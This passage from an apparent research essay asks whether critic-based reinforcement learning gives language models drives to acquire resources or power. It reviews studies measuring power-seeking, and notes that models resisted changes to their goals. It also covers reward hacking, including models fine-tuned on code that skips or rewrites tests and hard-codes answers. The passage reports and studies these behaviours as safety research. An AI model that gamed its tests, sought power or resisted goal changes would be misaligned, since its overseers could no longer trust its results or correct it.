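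The fall by the end of training is more reliable, and a model with 32 billion parameters showed a similar fall, from 35.5% to 22.4%. Alparslan and colleagues do not name the reinforcement-learning algorithm, so their results cannot show that the absence of a critic caused the fall. They suggest that a program that checks answers to mathematics and coding problems gives a model little direct incentive to acquire resources or deceive anyone. As in the access example, a behaviour that is no more common in successes than in failures gets no net reinforcement. Training on long tasks where resources help could have the opposite effect.

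The measurements also have weaknesses. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at step 200, compared with 88% for the final model. The researchers limited responses to 1,024 tokens, so if training made the model's reasoning longer, some later responses may have stopped before reaching a plan. That would lower the rate without any change in the model's goals. Instrumental reasoning in a response also does not show that the model would act on it.

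In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) tested actions instead. They had seven leading models administer a simulated Linux computer, in 2,800 tasks in total. After correcting for errors in the automated judging, they estimated each model's rate of power-seeking at between 0 and about 5%. The test detected every case when they explicitly prompted for power-seeking, so the low rates were not simply due to an insensitive test. Exploiting flaws in the task and resisting changes to a goal were more pronounced problems. The low rates are reassuring about these models in this setting, but comparing finished models does not show which part of their training was responsible.

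### Models that learn to cheat

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a reward without doing what the designers intended. A model that learns to do this in one kind of task might develop a more general motive, such as getting high scores by any means.

Researchers at OpenAI looked for wider effects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They tested a version of the reasoning model o3-mini that hacked its rewards, and a version of GPT-4o they had fine-tuned on 6,000 synthetic examples of cheating code. The code in these examples changed or skipped tests, or hard-coded the answers.

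Both models scored 0% on the main measure of general misalignment. However, an internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" was more active in the GPT-4o version than in a comparison model that had not learned to cheat. The GPT-4o version learned from examples, without rewards or a critic, so any change in its character came from imitation. Imitation is another way for a model to acquire a tendency without conditioned reinforcement.

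### A comparison that nobody has published

None of these studies trains the same model with and without a critic and then compares what the two versions seek. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) has the right kind of design but measures only performance. It compares GRPO with PPO at different settings of VAPO's length-dependent λ, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. In a long attempt, the final score's direct share of the credit for the first action was about 0.005%, 14% or 51%, depending on the version, so the amount of conditioned reinforcement varied widely.

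PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. On mathematics problems, GRPO overtook the PPO version that relied most on its critic at about 1,000 attempts per update. GRPO needed more attempts to catch up when tasks were longer or more complex. With a simulated running robot and 200 actions per attempt, two of the three PPO versions were still ahead at 65,536 attempts per update. Developers who train agents on long tasks may therefore return to critics for efficiency, whatever the effect on acquired drives.

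An experiment with keys and chests could test whether conditioned reinforcement produces a drive to collect keys. An experimenter could train agents with GRPO and with PPO at several values of λ until all of them opened equally many chests, then give them more keys than they could use. If conditioned reinforcement produces the drive, agents should collect fewer surplus keys as λ approaches 1. If the drive requires only that keys accompanied reward, all the agents should collect about the same number. Placing some keys where agents could reach them only by a new kind of action would help distinguish a drive from a habit.

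PPO with λ = 1 on complete attempts would be an important control. Its critic is only a baseline, so any difference from GRPO would need an explanation other than conditioned reinforcement.
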